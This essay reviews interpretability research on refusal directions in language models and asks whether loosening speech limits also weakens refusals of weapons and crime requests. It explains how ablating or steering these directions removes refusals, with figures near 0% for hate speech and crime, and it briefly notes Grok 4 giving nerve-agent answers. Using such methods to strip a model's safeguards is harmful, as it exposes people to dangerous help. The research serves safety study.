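Suppose a request for a nerve agent produces a refusal signal of strength 1 along a hazard direction *h*. The model also has a speech direction *s*, whose cosine with *h* is 0.5. To loosen only the limit on speech, someone removes everything along *s*. The hazard signal has a component of 0.5 along *s*, so *h* − 0.5*s* remains. Its strength along *h* is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

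A quarter of the hazard signal is gone, although nobody was trying to change it. For any cosine *c*, the share of the signal left is 1 − *c*², so a cosine of 0.1 would leave 99% and a cosine of 0.9 would leave 19%.

The loss changes the model's answer only if it brings the signal below the threshold for refusal. If the signal falls to 0.75, the model will still refuse with a threshold of 0.7, but it will answer with a threshold of 0.8. Refusals of disguised or ambiguous requests would probably fail first, because those requests probably produce a weaker signal even before the loss.

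### Hate speech and crime have similar directions

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 kinds of request that a model should decline or can't properly answer. The kinds include hate speech and help with crimes, but also questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. The researchers used three models with seven to nine billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero, so they concluded that refusal has more than one direction.

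Hate speech and help with crimes, the pair that matters most here, are an exception. The cosine between their directions was 0.917, so removing the hate-speech direction would leave only about 0.16 of the crime signal. For comparison, directions computed from different samples of hate-speech requests had an average cosine of 0.989 with one another. Gemma's refusals of hate speech and of crime were therefore just barely distinguishable.

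These categories don't exactly match the limits on offensive speech and dangerous help. Some of the hate-speech requests ask for threats or harassment, which are closer to crime than a tasteless joke is, and the crime category covers much more than weapons. Both sets of requests come from the same benchmark, SorryBench, so similar wording could have raised the cosine. But wording can't explain all of the similarity, because safety requests from another benchmark had cosines of 0.88 with hate speech and 0.89 with crime.

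Joad and colleagues then removed a single, general safety direction and counted how many requests each model still refused:

| Requests still refused after the change | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Questions with missing information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |

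Refusals of hate speech and of crime both almost disappeared, while many refusals unrelated to safety remained. Each figure is based on 47 requests that Gemma had originally refused. Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of them beforehand, so only Gemma's column is a true before-and-after comparison.

This is good evidence that one change can remove both limits, but it doesn't test whether loosening one loosens the other, because the researchers removed a general safety direction. They also ran a closer test, removing only the hate-speech direction. On a pool of refused requests of all 11 kinds, this turned few refusals into answers: 0.4% in Gemma, 6.5% in Qwen and 19.1% in Llama.

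Because 0.4% of Gemma's pool is a single request, Gemma must have kept refusing hate speech too. The change therefore failed to loosen the speech limit, so it can't show how loosening that limit would affect the one on dangerous help. The result also shows that cosine similarity predicts behaviour poorly, since by simple arithmetic Gemma should have lost most of its crime signal.

The share of refusals that a direction removes also depends on which requests researchers use to compute it. A direction computed from one general safety dataset removed only 2% to 14% of refusals in the pool. In the main text, Joad and colleagues report that a direction drawn evenly from all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87%, and they take this as a sign of a shared core. In their appendix, however, directions built that way removed only 27% to 46% on average, and the higher figures belong to other directions. A shared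 core probably exists, since some single directions did remove most refusals, but it is harder to isolate than the main text suggests.

### Why distinct refusals can fail together

The two kinds of refusal can be more tightly linked in behaviour than the cosines suggest, partly because a general safety direction lies between the specific ones. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, the speech and hazard directions are 60 degrees apart. A direction midway between them is 30 degrees from each, a cosine of about 0.87. Removing it leaves only 0.25 of either signal, whereas removing the speech direction left 0.75 of the hazard signal. Removing what the two directions share can therefore make both refusals fail, even when the directions clearly differ.

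A model may also recognize different dangers separately but refuse them through much the same process. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters. At the end of the user's request, the models' activations grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful, but just before the answer began, the grouping depended mainly on whether the model was going to refuse. Harmful requests that a model wrongly answered were still grouped with other harmful requests at the earlier point.

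To check that these were two separate signals, the researchers asked the models whether harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to make the models answer yes. They still answered no when the researchers strengthened the refusal direction, as though it led them to decline a request without changing their assessment of its harmfulness.

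Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions were more alike. This would explain how a model could stop refusing both a request for a slur and a request for help with a nerve agent while still recognizing the difference between them. Anything that weakens the later, more general refusal stage weakens both refusals.

They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal judgement that the requests were harmful. Grok 4's nerve-agent answers of July 2025 fit this pattern, but the evidence for that is a summary of the model's written reasoning, not a measurement of its activations.

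Other evidence for a common stage comes from sparse autoencoders, the tool that OpenAI used to find persona features in GPT-4o. For each kind of request, Joad and colleagues picked the 1,000 features most closely associated with refusal, out of 16,384. Hate speech and crime shared between 913 and 964 of these, depending on the layer. Hate speech shared just as many with questions that treat the model as a person, even though the cosine for that pair was only 0.42. The overlap is therefore better evidence that refusals of all kinds use common features than that hate speech and crime are specially linked.

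The same researchers also strengthened each of the 11 directions in turn. At high strength, every direction made the models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the hate-speech direction made Gemma and Llama refuse all 200 requests in the test. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model warned about harm or said that an AI has no body. A developer who tightened a speech limit by strengthening its direction this much would get a model that refused nearly everything.

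The common stage seems to extend beyond safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals because the model doesn't know the answer. The two share a dominant direction, and features specific to each emerge sharply only in the final layers.

There is also evidence that a change can affect one kind of refusal with little effect on another. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its system prompt, and found a cosine of 0.25 between the directions for the two. Switching off features associated with harmful requests cut refusals of such requests from 100% to 55%, but Gemma still refused every question about its system prompt. Switching off features associated with the system prompt cut refusals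 of questions about it from 100% to 35%, but Gemma still refused 95% of harmful requests.

The tests covered at most 20 requests of each kind, none about hate speech. Much of the fall in refusals with the system prompt was a change of wording, because Gemma often deflected the question instead of formally refusing and disclosed little more than before. Counting refusals alone would therefore have made the limit look much looser than it was.

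Khindkar and Povarova also repeat a warning from Wollschläger and colleagues that even directions at right angles may not act independently. Later layers can combine signals that are separate earlier on, so a low cosine doesn't guarantee that changing one limit will leave the other unchanged. A high cosine isn't conclusive either, as Gemma's hate-speech result showed. One possible reason is backup features. Prakash and colleagues found some that stay dormant until something suppresses the features that normally produce a refusal.

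### Removing political refusals while keeping safety refusals

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report the clearest case of separation in a large model in *Refusal Steering*. They studied Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba that refuses most questions about sensitive Chinese politics. They adjusted the model's activations as it answered, without retraining it, and measured refusals on 340 political questions and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. They counted evasive or state-aligned answers as refusals. They also tested the method on two smaller Qwen models.

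| Model and version of the method | Political refusals, before → after | JailbreakBench refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, best version | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| 80B, seven other versions | 92.35% → 27–67% | 99% → 81–92% |
| 4B reasoning model | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B model without reasoning | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

In the best version, political refusals fell by almost three-quarters, while the model refused exactly as many harmful requests as before. This should have been impossible if all its refusals had depended on one indivisible mechanism.

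But García-Ferrero and colleagues were aiming for this outcome. An automatic search chose, from the settings that removed enough political refusals, the one that least changed the model's responses to questions it already answered. Even so, the other seven versions all lost some safety refusals. The 99% is therefore evidence that political refusals can be loosened separately from safety refusals, but not that this is the usual result. JailbreakBench also includes subjects such as fraud and disinformation, so the score doesn't measure weapons refusals in particular.

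The smaller models lost far more. The researchers believe the 80B model has enough capacity to represent different kinds of refusal separately, while the 4B models compress them together. They did not test this explanation, and the large model also has a different architecture. If they are right, experiments on small models, including those by Joad and colleagues, may exaggerate how closely the two limits are linked in a commercial chatbot.

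The researchers also applied the change in reverse, to make the 80B model refuse more political questions from around the world. They raised refusals from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary requests, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they pushed refusals towards 100%, the model also refused most ordinary requests.

How separate political and safety refusals are may also depend on who trained the model. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared the directions for sensitive Chinese politics and for safety in models from several laboratories. In three laboratories' models, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.05, so by the simple arithmetic, removing the political direction would leave almost all of the safety signal. In a fourth laboratory's model, the cosine was 0.93 in the early layers, which would leave only about 14%. Frank worked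 alone and used small sets of prompts, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result suggests that how closely the two kinds of refusal are linked is not a fixed property of language models.

Frank also describes a problem with counting refusals. Across three generations of one model family, refusals of political questions fell from 25% to zero, while the answers became as slanted towards the Chinese government's position as his scale could record. A test that counted only refusals would make it look as if the limit had disappeared.

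The larger difficulty is that state-censored topics differ from slurs and crude humour. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) separates censorship, which often reflects outside rules and political pressure, from refusals that protect people from harm. A developer may train political censorship separately, on a few subjects, but is more likely to teach a model to refuse slurs and harassment in the same harmlessness training that covers weapons. Political refusals may therefore be unusually easy to remove on their own. A test of R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek R1, would have the same limitation.

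Grok's permission to make politically incorrect claims falls somewhere between these cases. A request to argue an unpopular position on immigration is much like the political questions in the Qwen experiment, while a request for an antisemitic joke is closer to the hate speech that overlapped heavily with crime in Gemma. Even within one model, loosening the limit on political arguments could therefore leave weapons refusals intact while loosening the limit on hateful jokes weakened them.

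### Blunt and targeted changes

These findings seem to conflict mostly because the changes differed in precision. An imprecise change weakens what refusals have in common, so it loosens the limits on both offensive speech and dangerous help. A targeted change can loosen a limit on speech while barely affecting the limit on dangerous help, at least for political subjects in a large model, but someone has to design it to do that and check the result.

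Developers can also train a model to separate the two kinds of refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models that learned to begin each refusal with a marker for its category, which made it possible to adjust the refusal rate for one category without changing the others. A company that wanted an irreverent but safe chatbot could train it this way instead of relying on whatever links the model had formed by itself.

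For Grok, it therefore matters how xAI loosened its limits on speech. Rewarding a model whenever it answers instead of declining could weaken its weapons refusals, even without teaching it a nasty character. Rewarding it for answering contentious questions while also training it to refuse weapons requests would be more targeted. xAI describes training Grok 4.20 on harmless and harmful requests together, which fits the targeted approach. xAI has not published enough about the training of Grok 3 or the July 2025 version of Grok 4 to show which approach it used.

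Training also changes more of a model than these experiments do, since it can alter what the model recognizes and what character it adopts, as well as how readily it refuses. Someone with access to a Grok model before and after its training on speech could at least measure whether the general refusal signal had weakened.
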